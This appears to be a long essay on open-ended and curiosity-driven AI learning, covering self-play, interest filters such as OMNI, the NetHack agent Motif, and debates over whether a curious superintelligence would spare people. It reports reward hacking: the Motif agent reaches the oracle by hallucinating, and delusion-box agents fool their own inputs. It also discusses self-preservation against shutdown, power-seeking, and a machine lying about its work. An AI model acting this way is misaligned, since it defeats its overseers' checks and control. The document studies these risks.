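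Larger models gained more from self-play. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion connections, 10.2 for seven billion and 13.2 for fourteen billion. On tests that resembled the self-play puzzles, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. These results are encouraging for supporters, who expect the method to matter most for the strongest systems. They also suggest that the method depends on what the model already knew.

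Self-play also improved Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, raising its overall score by 3.2 points from 16.0. Training it instead on an existing set of human mathematics problems produced a slightly larger gain of 4.5 points. Some of the model's reasoning alarmed the researchers.

All these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the experiments are best read as showing only that the loop works. A model can write its own exercises, check its answers with a program, and get better at problems that people wrote. Later experiments have tested whether it can keep improving this way.

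### The ceiling on human data

The best-known argument for moving beyond human teaching is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but they do not think imitation alone can make it superhuman at many of the things that matter. They write that most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system has already been used or soon will be. No amount of such data would include a theorem that nobody has proved yet.

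Silver and Sutton also see a limit in the way people mark a system's work. When an expert judges a plan by reading it, a plan that is better than the expert realises gets a poor mark, and training then makes the system less likely to propose similar plans. They call the result an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They propose letting the system act and rewarding it for what happens. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

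Human habits of thought may be limiting too. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained on human reasoning might have explained a physical problem by spirits five thousand years ago, by God a thousand years ago, and by Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. Better marks from the experts of the day would not have helped it get past these ways of thinking. People got past each one by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that a system that can't run its own tests will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

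A learner therefore needs a source of data that improves as the learner does. Silver and Sutton argue that a strong agent will soon outgrow any fixed recipe for generating practice material, whereas its own attempts get harder and more varied as it gets better. They give as an example AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts with a proof checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that have changed how people play.

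These examples support learning from experience better than they support self-set tasks. People wrote the olympiad problems and AlphaProof's first hundred thousand proofs. In most of the future systems the essay describes, a person still picks the goal, such as getting fitter or learning Spanish, and the system works out how to reach it. A reader could accept everything Silver and Sutton write about the ceiling and still conclude that people should keep choosing the problems, as long as they stop relying on their own judgment to grade the answers.

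That conclusion fails only if having people choose the problems would itself limit how far a system can improve. Zhao and colleagues think it eventually will, once people can no longer write problems that are hard enough. A defender of self-set tasks could add that people mostly ask questions using concepts they already have. Nobody before Newton, for example, could have set an exercise in calculus. A system that works only on our questions might miss those that can't be stated without a new idea.

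Developments since the essay appeared fit a modest version of the argument. AI can now solve major problems in mathematics, as even the protesting Fields medallists accept, so a system that starts from human text can go well beyond what the text contains. But the leading models are also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which is roughly what Silver and Sutton recommended. Their claim was about imitation "in isolation", and hardly anyone builds systems that way any more. The stronger idea, that a system would go further if it started with little or no human data, has had no comparable test outside games.

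Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems that learned purely from experience did very well in closed worlds with a clear score but never moved on to open-ended problems. Physicists raised a related difficulty when Silver spoke in Heidelberg in 2025, as Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that a learning system might in principle control the magnets that steer protons around CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A system that learned by trial and error would sooner or later send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer added that the method suits problems where experiments are fast and practically free, and that real experiments take time and money. Silver agreed that such systems should learn where the mistakes are small.

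### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to test the idea on a large scale. His new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). In September it added six senior people whom it calls cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, including Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on a system that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II.

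Silver explains the company's purpose in a statement published by NVIDIA, the chip maker that is both a partner and an investor. Silver says that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people already know. The harder problem is to build systems that "discover new knowledge for themselves", which Silver thinks requires a very different approach, in which they learn from experience. Silver had also told the Heidelberg audience that supplying a machine with human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI".

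The company calls the system it is building a "superlearner". According to the announcement, it will learn from rich forms of experience quite unlike human language, which may require new kinds of networks and training methods. A superlearner would have to generate its data during training, acting and learning from the results in a tight loop. Much of the joint work with NVIDIA is on hardware and software fast enough to run that loop.

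*Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer. Silver seems less hostile to large language models (LLMs) than that. In FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecaster quotes him as saying that language, video and code "are in good hands", which suggests that the company means to work on what language models leave out. Silver has also called human data a fossil fuel.

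So far there is nothing to evaluate. Some time after the September hirings, FutureSearch found no papers, benchmark results, demonstrations or timeline from the company. It put the most likely date of a first public result around November 2027, with a 51% chance that the result would come from games or simulated environments. FutureSearch also reported that *Wired* found Silver "cagey" even about what the training simulations are.

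Silver's public statements also leave unclear who will choose the superlearner's problems, since a system can learn without human data and still work on tasks that people set. Ineffable has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", so it evidently expects people to build the worlds in which its system learns. Those people will decide what the system can discover there, and perhaps also what counts as success.

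## The case for self-set challenges filtered by human interest

A robot that sets its own challenges in a kitchen will never run out of them. Once it can lay a fork to the left of a plate, it can learn to lay the fork a centimetre further left, then at a slight angle, then with a spoon beside it. Each arrangement is new and the robot improves with practice, so a reward for learning progress could keep it practising these variations indefinitely. People who hold the middle position agree that the system should generate the challenges, since no teacher could write enough of them, but they want it to practise only those that a person would consider worth learning.

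An AI that sets its own challenges needs some way to tell which ones would interest people. Researchers have tried many formulas for novelty and diversity, but Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that agents tend to satisfy these formulas with trivial results that differ only superficially. They propose asking a language model instead. People often write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing can help keep the challenges tied to human interests.

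### How OMNI picks the next task

OMNI first estimates learning progress. It tests the agent on its tasks from time to time and keeps two running averages of the success rate on each, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. When the agent starts to succeed more often, the fast average rises above the slow one, and the gap between them is the learning progress. A gap in the other direction also counts, because it means the agent is forgetting the task. OMNI also corrects for tasks that an agent could complete by acting at random, and gives extra weight to changes at low success rates.

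Next, OMNI sends a language model a description of the world, a list of what the agent already does well, and the candidate tasks. The model predicts which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI then multiplies the weight of every task predicted to be boring by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights start out equal to learning progress, and that the agent can already collect two pieces of wood:

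| Task | Learning progress | Chance of practice without the filter | Chance with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect three pieces of wood | 0.30 | 50% | 0.3% |
| Collect four pieces of wood | 0.20 | 33% | 0.2% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.10 | 17% | 99.5% |

The researchers tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated the same actions in larger numbers, and 1,023 that the agent would always fail. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction, such as going to one object and then picking up another. The last test was in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had done them.

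The table gives the number of tasks learned in a typical run. A task counted as learned if its success rate reached 20% in the first two worlds or exceeded 60% in the kitchen.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

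On Crafter's interesting tasks, the average success rate was 10% with random choice, 52% with learning progress alone and 78% with OMNI. Even with OMNI's filter, at least 67 of the 82 tasks the agent learned were boring ones it had hardly practised, presumably because making tools requires collecting a lot of wood.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The two rival methods used tasks that a program had assembled at random, most of which were too difficult. OMNI's lead may come more from GPT-4's judgments of which tasks are feasible than from its judgments of which are interesting.

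In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did nearly as well as a filter that already had the right answers, though the researchers had deliberately designed Crafter's boring tasks to be uninteresting. In further tests, the model coped with tasks that combined two old ones or merely reworded an old one. So a language model can recognise repetition, which was the original problem. Choosing between two new research questions is a harder test of taste. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, found that a language model's ratings match mathematicians' selections well but imperfectly. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) reports that the models closest to human taste on human-written problems were not reliably the closest on machine-written ones.

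Zhang and colleagues also expect the filter to become less reliable, as an automatic grader would, if developers train a task generator to satisfy it. They suggest retraining the filter on new human judgements as often as necessary. In language-model self-play, developers can also guide the proposer with reference problems that people wrote.

### Writing the world as well as the task

OMNI's tasks all took place in worlds that people had built. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the worlds too, as Python code for a physics simulator.

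Their system keeps an archive of the tasks it has learned and those it has failed. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one. Another language model call turns the description into code for the objects, their movements, the reward and the conditions for ending the attempt. If the code does not run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The archive is too long for one prompt, so a second check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. The researchers liken this to having an idea after reading a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new.

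A simulated robot practises a task only after it passes the filter, starting from what the robot learned on the most similar task. In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then combined the two into a harder bridge, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. By the end of the run, the robot had learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the filter had rejected one.

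To test what the filter contributed, the researchers removed the interest check and every request for interesting tasks. The system then produced a narrower range of tasks. It also produced fewer tasks that counted as new, learnable and interesting. However, that count used a language model to classify tasks as interesting, which favours a system that uses one as its filter. The comparison of range avoids this bias, but it comes from runs in which the researchers skipped training and assumed the robot would succeed at every task.

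The experiments also did not show that the robot became more capable in general, since the researchers trained a separate agent for each task. Some of the recorded successes may be wrong. Fifty people judged whether the robot had completed a task, and their judgments matched the automatic check 72.7% of the time.

### Interesting to whom

OMNI's language model stands in for a human judge. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in a way that makes the choice of judge explicit. A system produces a series of things, which might be aircraft designs, proofs or strategies for a game. An observer tries to predict each one from those that came before. Let *loss(t, T)* be the observer's expected error in predicting item number *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer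 if its output is both novel and learnable:

- **Novelty.** For any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with loss(t, T′) > loss(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, loss(t′, T) < loss(t, T). Seeing more of the series makes the rest easier to predict.

Television static, which traps agents that seek surprise, does not count as novel because it gets no harder to predict once the observer knows that the pixels are random. If the television keeps switching to new, unrelated kinds of noise, its output is not learnable, because seeing earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next one.

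Although the definition does not mention interest, the loss depends on it, because the observer decides which features are worth predicting. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers will ignore the font and study the method.

The same output can therefore be open-ended for one observer but not for another. A mouse could find every new aircraft design surprising but learn nothing from any of them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them all and find none new. An engineering student is somewhere in between. AlphaZero's play soon becomes too strange for an average Go player to learn from, though an expert can follow it for longer.

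A system can also be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, which learned from the new moves it found in self-play. By that standard, a system could remain open-ended long after people could no longer follow what it was doing. A theorem that no mathematician could understand would count as a discovery if it helped the system predict or prove the next one, but it would not count if the observer were human.

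Hughes and colleagues argue that safety requires putting human observers first, because people cannot guide a system whose products they don't understand. They think usefulness also requires this, since a system that explores all of mathematics could end up proving obscure theorems. But the system can then advance no faster than people can learn. Hughes and colleagues hope to ease this limit with systems that explain their discoveries or are designed to teach, though people would still need time to learn from them.

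Even a filter like OMNI's may not enforce the limit. A language model can consider far more at once than a person can, so it might keep approving tasks as interesting after humans can no longer follow them.

### Motif and the imaginary oracle

A model of human taste can also supply the reward itself. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried this in NetHack, a notoriously difficult game in which a player explores a dungeon full of monsters. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game displays a short message, for example that a door has opened. The researchers had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compare pairs of these messages and pick the one it preferred. They then fitted a number *r* to each message so that:

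probability of preferring message A to message B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's number is 1 higher than B's, the model should prefer A about 73% of the time. The game-playing agent received *r* as a reward whenever a message that was well-liked enough appeared. The reward shrank each time a message repeated within a game, so the agent could not do well by opening the same door over and over.

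Klissarov and colleagues call this an intrinsic reward because it does not come from the game's score. But it is closer to borrowed common sense, and it does not measure surprise or learning progress.

An agent trained only on this reward got a higher score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down into the dungeon, where it met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent fought more monsters near the surface, gained experience and lived longer. Some of this success came from hints in the prompt that gold, combat and going deeper were good. Without them the agent did less well, though still respectably. People could also steer the agent with a sentence. Telling Llama 2 to prefer agents that collect gold raised the amount collected by 106%, and a similar sentence about combat raised kills by 150%.

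A problem appeared when the researchers combined Llama 2's reward with one from the game. The task was to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and no earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. The agent trained on both rewards completed the task about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, then killed and ate it, which made the agent hallucinate. The agent then stood near another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the oracle. The game's check registered an oracle nearby and marked the task complete.

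An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found this trick. The combined agent had learned from Llama 2's reward to survive long enough to use it. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards that produce reasonable behaviour separately may not do so together. The fault lay in the game's check, and when the researchers stopped counting hallucinated oracles, Motif still did well, though it succeeded less often. They also reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning nearly the same, and the new agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on such a filter, because nobody could have guessed from the two prompts which one would lead to the mold.

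### Robots with a purpose

A curious robot in somebody's home might search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) gives these examples and proposes limiting the robot's curiosity with a *purpose*, which is what its designers and users want from it, stated so that it applies anywhere. One purpose might be to sort fruit into separate containers. The robot stores its own version of the purpose, called a *desire*, and works out for itself what that requires in a particular kitchen, perhaps putting bananas in the basket and pears on the plate. The approach depends on the desire matching the purpose.

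Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to make the match. One model discusses a vague request with the user until the user accepts its restatement. Another breaks the request into *missions*, each with a weight for its importance. A third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that should reach zero only when the mission is complete. For moving a red apple to the right side of a table, where *x* is the apple's position from left to right, the drive was:

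drive = max(0, 0.5 − x)

At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and the robot can reduce it by moving the apple to the right. The drive is zero from x = 0.5 onwards. The formula alone would also give zero if the apple rolled off the right-hand edge.

The system was tested on 45 vague requests for three different jobs. Its restated requests came close to what the user meant only when it could converse with the user, whether or not it also had a picture of the desired result. Having a picture did cut the average number of exchanges from 4.5 to three. The hardest job was stacking cylinders by size, where the drives were invalid in six of 15 cases. In a separate test, a robot had to put a cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. It usually needed three or four steps, close to the minimum.

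These drives specify the end state of a particular job, so the robot can choose little beyond how to reach it. Baldassarre and colleagues also consider less specific purposes, such as learning everything useful about handling fruit and vegetables. A purpose like that would let the robot set itself a much wider range of tasks, but the robot could also misinterpret it in many more ways.

### Accepting some misalignment

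Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), from the same European project (PILLAR-Robots), conclude in *Acceptable Misalignment* that no such bound will ever be perfect. They consider two ways of making a robot follow human values. Engineers could try to build a robot that is itself a moral agent, but nobody knows how, and its values might turn out different from ours. Or they could give it a set of values to follow, but someone would have to choose those values without being able to consult everyone. A short list would be vague, and a long one might contradict itself. People's values also change, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions that people take for granted.

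van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. For a robot, they require credible limits on the harm it could do. Somebody must also be able to justify the remaining risk publicly, including who bears it and whether those people had any say. And the judgement must stay open to revision, as it did for playgrounds when hotter summers began to make the equipment burn children.

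They would introduce robots in stages. Developers would first test the machine and remove features that mislead people about its abilities, such as eyes that cannot see. Experts would then decide where it could be used. Places such as museums and hospitals would try it under supervision and rule out learned behaviours that caused trouble. People could have it at home only after that.

The argument establishes that alignment will be imperfect, but not by how much, which a hospital would need to know. It also relies on people being able to anticipate roughly what a robot might do. Van Lier and colleagues point out that people can do this with animals. Nobody can predict a dog's next move, but everyone knows it can bite and can't drive a car. A robot's body limits it in a similar way, even while it keeps learning. Software that can act across the internet has no such obvious limits, and the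 researchers leave open how their framework would apply to systems based on language models. They do hold that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, and that developers should not deploy a system whose risks they cannot credibly limit. An open-ended learner with wide access to computer networks might well fail to meet that standard.

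## The case that curiosity is itself a good value for a machine

The case for a filter like OMNI's is that a machine's curiosity is useful but needs steering. Other people think curiosity is good in itself and would make it a final goal, whatever problems the machine practised on. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is a prediction that a curious machine would protect people because it would find them interesting. The other is a moral judgement that a mind with its own curiosity and play would be worth having even if it shared none of our other values. The judgement could be right even if the prediction is wrong, because a valuable mind can still be dangerous to live with.

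### Why a curious machine might protect people

Elon Musk made the best-known version of the prediction in July 2023, when he launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He said that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI was probably the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids, even combined, were probably less interesting than humanity.

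Musk preferred making a machine curious to giving it moral rules, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a machine trained to be good might become the opposite. Scott Alexander (2023), in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, shares the first worry but sees little evidence for the second. He points out that OpenAI's heavy training of ChatGPT against praising Hitler produced a chatbot that refuses to do it.

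Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe. Musk argued that a machine with that goal would want more intelligence, and more kinds of it, to exist, because understanding depends on intelligence. It would also be curious about where humanity is heading, and it could find out only if humanity continued. He called these outcomes probable, not certain. But he doesn't believe people can stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so he thinks the best they can do is try to give it good values. In October 2026 he told a gathering of Tesla owners that the first of those values should be the pursuit of truth, and that a machine's principles must not contradict one another, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix in *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026).

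Schmidhuber, whose curious programs of 1990 began this line of research, had already made a similar prediction. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says that machines smarter than people will be "super interested in us" until they understand life and civilisation. After that, he says, they will care more about one another and leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. According to the description of a later interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, AI scientists will also want to protect life because their own origins fascinate them.

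Written out, Musk's argument needs four premises:

1. Developers can build a machine that values understanding for its own sake.
2. The machine would learn more from people than from anything else it could do with the land, energy and matter that people use.
3. It would not run out of things to learn from them.
4. It would learn most by leaving them alive, free and well.

Schmidhuber can do without the third, because he expects the machines to have moved away by the time they lose interest.

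### Fruit flies, robots and lizard-people

Alexander disputes the fourth premise by noting that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this "rarely ends well for the ...". A curious machine might learn more from human suffering than from human happiness. It might make half of humanity happy and the other half miserable to have a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and study the rest in simulation, which would take fewer resources than keeping a civilisation running.

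A defender can answer that captivity changes the behavior a curious machine would want to study. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live has to watch them in a forest, because they behave differently in a laboratory. Human history also can't be repeated, so a machine that interfered would never find out how it would have gone otherwise. A careful learner has a further reason not to interfere, since it doesn't yet know what questions it will have later and can't study something it has destroyed.

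This answer gives the machine a reason to keep some people undisturbed. It gives much less reason to keep eight billion of them, or to help any who fall ill, since treating them would disturb the data. And a biologist with a thousand undisturbed chimpanzees may still take twenty for experiments. Patel pointed out to Musk that people try to understand the universe without trying to expand the chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for them. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to. That may be a good plan, but Grok's loyalty to humans would come from Musk's instruction rather than from curiosity.

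The second premise compares people with everything else the machine could make out of the same atoms, though Musk usually compares them with rocks. Patel accepted that people are more interesting than rocks but doubted that they are more interesting than whatever the machine could turn them into. Alexander asks whether they are more interesting than a species of sentient lizard-people. After studying humans for a thousand years, the machine might prefer to study the lizards.

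Musk's reply to Patel is the best argument on his side. He said that variety matters as well as quantity, and that by eliminating humanity the machine would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots, all much like those it already had, and lose everything it might have learned from humanity. Schmidhuber's figure for sunlight strengthens the argument. If space has a billion times more sunlight than reaches the Earth, a machine that left the Earth alone would give up roughly a billionth of the available energy, so even a modest interest in people would be reason enough to do so.

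But the machine would start out on Earth, where the power stations and mines are, and would need them most before it could leave. Schmidhuber's rule is that we should fear those who share our goals and have to fight us for them. He doesn't expect such a fight, and points out that there are still plenty of frogs even though people are much smarter than frogs. Yet he grants that people have exterminated many species by accident. This can happen without any hostility, when people have a use for the place where the animals live.

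The best evidence against the third premise comes from Schmidhuber himself. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that an AI that understood life would lose interest in it, as people do with anything they understand. Compression progress, his measure of what is interesting, implies this, because a learner gets no reward from a pattern it has mastered. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they returned to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

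Defenders of curiosity can say that people, unlike the digits of pi, keep changing. A culture that keeps producing new music and new sciences might never become fully predictable. But under Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, its products would have to stay both new and learnable for the machine, which is doubtful if the machine is far more intelligent than we are.

### Building the right kind of curiosity

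The first premise raises an old problem, which is that the same reward can fit several goals. Alexander imagines a machine that explores ruined Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons, and so passes every test of curiosity its trainers can devise. Its actual goal may be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, the simplest way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. A machine curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because new people would make the world harder to understand.

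Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is weak evidence about curiosity, because an instruction to a chatbot is very different from a reward for learning. But it does show that xAI failed to foresee the effect of one sentence about truth.

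Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that success would be no better, because a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal: happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This objection combines the second and fourth premises, and it is hard to answer as long as truth is the only thing the machine values. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan.

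Truth-seeking also differs from truth-telling, because curiosity gives a machine a reason to have accurate beliefs but no reason to share them. Patel pointed out that a machine rewarded for designing a rocket engine could lie about what it had done. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since nobody can fool physics and a rocket with a bad design blows up. That doesn't answer Patel's objection, because a machine can be right about the physics and still deceive the people who asked for the engine.

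Alexander adds that the owner of a machine that follows orders can tell it to act curiously, and can also tell it to stop if it starts cutting people open. But if a machine's only final goal is curiosity, nobody can stop it by appealing to anything else it values.

### An agent that gains nothing by fooling itself

One advantage of curiosity can be put in mathematical terms. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an ideal agent that needs no teacher and no rewards from outside, because all it seeks is knowledge of its surroundings. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds. Each is a program that predicts what the agent will see after each action, and each has a prior probability. Whenever the agent makes an observation, it rules out the worlds that predicted something else. In the version that Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*,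 analyse, it tries to rule out as much as it can by some distant future time:

utility = −(total prior probability of the worlds not yet ruled out)

Suppose an agent faces three closed doors, and behind each is a lamp that may be on or off. There are eight possible worlds, each with a probability of 1/8, so their total probability is 1 before the agent looks. Opening one door leaves four worlds with a total of 0.5, and opening all three leaves one world with a probability of 0.125.

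Ring and Orseau then give the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its inputs before it receives them. They compare what four kinds of agent would do with one.

- A reinforcement-learning agent makes the box report the maximum reward at every step. It does so once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 ÷ (2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects from honest work on a scale from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%.
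- An agent with a fixed goal feeds itself the observations that count as reaching the goal.
- An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly shows itself something perfectly predictable and stops looking at the world.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. Suppose it programs the box to show a lit lamp behind every door. All eight worlds agree that it will then see lit lamps, so it rules out none of them and the total stays at 1.

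The NetHack agent that reached the oracle by eating a yellow mold and hallucinating had, in effect, found a delusion box. A knowledge-seeking agent would have learned very little from the trick after the first time. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best suited to a general AI in the real world, where an agent has many ways to deceive itself. Their arguments are mostly informal, and their agents have unlimited computing power, so the work gives a reason to be interested in such agents but doesn't show how to build one.

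Like other agents that seek surprise, the early version "gets distracted by noise", as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) puts it. The remedy is to count changes in the agent's beliefs in place of surprises. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives the formula:

information gain = uncertainty before the observation − uncertainty after it

If eight worlds are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is three bits, and opening a door cuts it to two, a gain of one bit. Watching someone flip a fair coin gains the agent nothing, because all eight worlds gave heads a 50% chance. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an agent built this way does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

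None of this protects people. The formula counts possible worlds and has no term for people. If the doors hid facts about how people react to a poison, the calculation would give the same result. The agent avoids traps that would end its own learning, but a catastrophe for humanity need not be one of them.

Ring and Orseau also consider what happens when the world can alter the agent's program. The knowledge-seeking agent then tries to survive, since it can't learn if it is broken. People who could switch it off would be among the dangers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists self-preservation and power-seeking among the subgoals that help with almost any goal, and they would help with learning too. Its alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain the world without acting in it. That would keep much of the understanding Musk hopes for without an agent that explores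 the world, but it would also rule out the self-run experiments that Silver and Sutton consider essential.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the danger of exploration more precise in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study reinforcement learners that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any world a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that trying something once more would bring maximum reward forever. If a course of action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each time, the chance of avoiding disaster is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless the world offers near-perfect reward forever, any given event will eventually either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring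 about.

The proof was written with the agent's own destruction in mind, but it works for any event that would show up in the agent's observations, which could include a disaster for people. The result doesn't apply directly to a pure knowledge-seeker, which has no outside reward to chase, and it doesn't establish how long the disaster would take to happen. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a thorough explorer will be harmless by nature.

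Cohen and colleagues also note that if such an agent starts with finite uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information. In the example, the three doors held three bits. Once the agent has learned those bits, the lamps no longer matter to it, and neither would people it had finished studying.

Their remedy is an agent called Mentee. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to a mentor, possibly a human, who chooses the actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. Because curiosity affects when Mentee explores but the mentor controls how, the design is closer to the human anchors of the middle position than to Musk's plan.

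### A future of all work and no play

The second claim starts from the idea that a future full of very capable minds could still be bad if nobody in it did anything for its own sake. This claim does not depend on curiosity keeping anybody safe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Minds that run on computers could copy themselves quickly, and those that earned the most could afford the most copies. Suppose hard-working minds increase by 10% a month, and minds that take a little time off for jokes and music increase by 9%. If they start out in equal numbers, the hard workers will outnumber the others by about 240 to 1 after fifty years. Play can disappear this way without anyone forbidding it. In a still bleaker version, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules until no conscious beings are left to enjoy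 what an advanced economy continues to produce.

Bostrom presents this as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast. He argues that play evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, and that it may not stay useful. To protect it, he suggests some form of global coordination strong enough to restrain the competition.

Training a model only on paid work applies a similar pressure on a small scale. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and unrewarded behaviour survives only as long as it doesn't get in the way. The analogy is limited, because a model that has read millions of jokes in pretraining will not forget them all when it later learns to fill in tax returns. But it does cast doubt on the assumption that economic tasks must be the more human choice. Bostrom lists humour, games, art, friendship and scientific discovery among the things that give human life much of its meaning.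 People do a great deal of paid work only to have time and money for such things, so a training set made up entirely of jobs would leave out much of what people value.

So a developer who wants a machine to share human values has some reason to let it play. Whether people or the machine choose its tasks doesn't determine whether it gets to play, because people also pick problems for fun, as mathematicians often do and as Gowers did at 11.

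Yudkowsky, who rejects Musk's prediction, thinks this part is important. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he argues that a machine which explores only as a means to something else will eventually stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example. An agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or try another that gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. It starts by assigning a 50% chance to that moment never coming. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it raises that chance to about 99%. Another try is now worth at most 0.455, against 0.5 for the safe action, so it never tries again. This is sensible, as Cohen and colleagues say, but a civilisation of such agents would find the best thing it could do and then do it forever.

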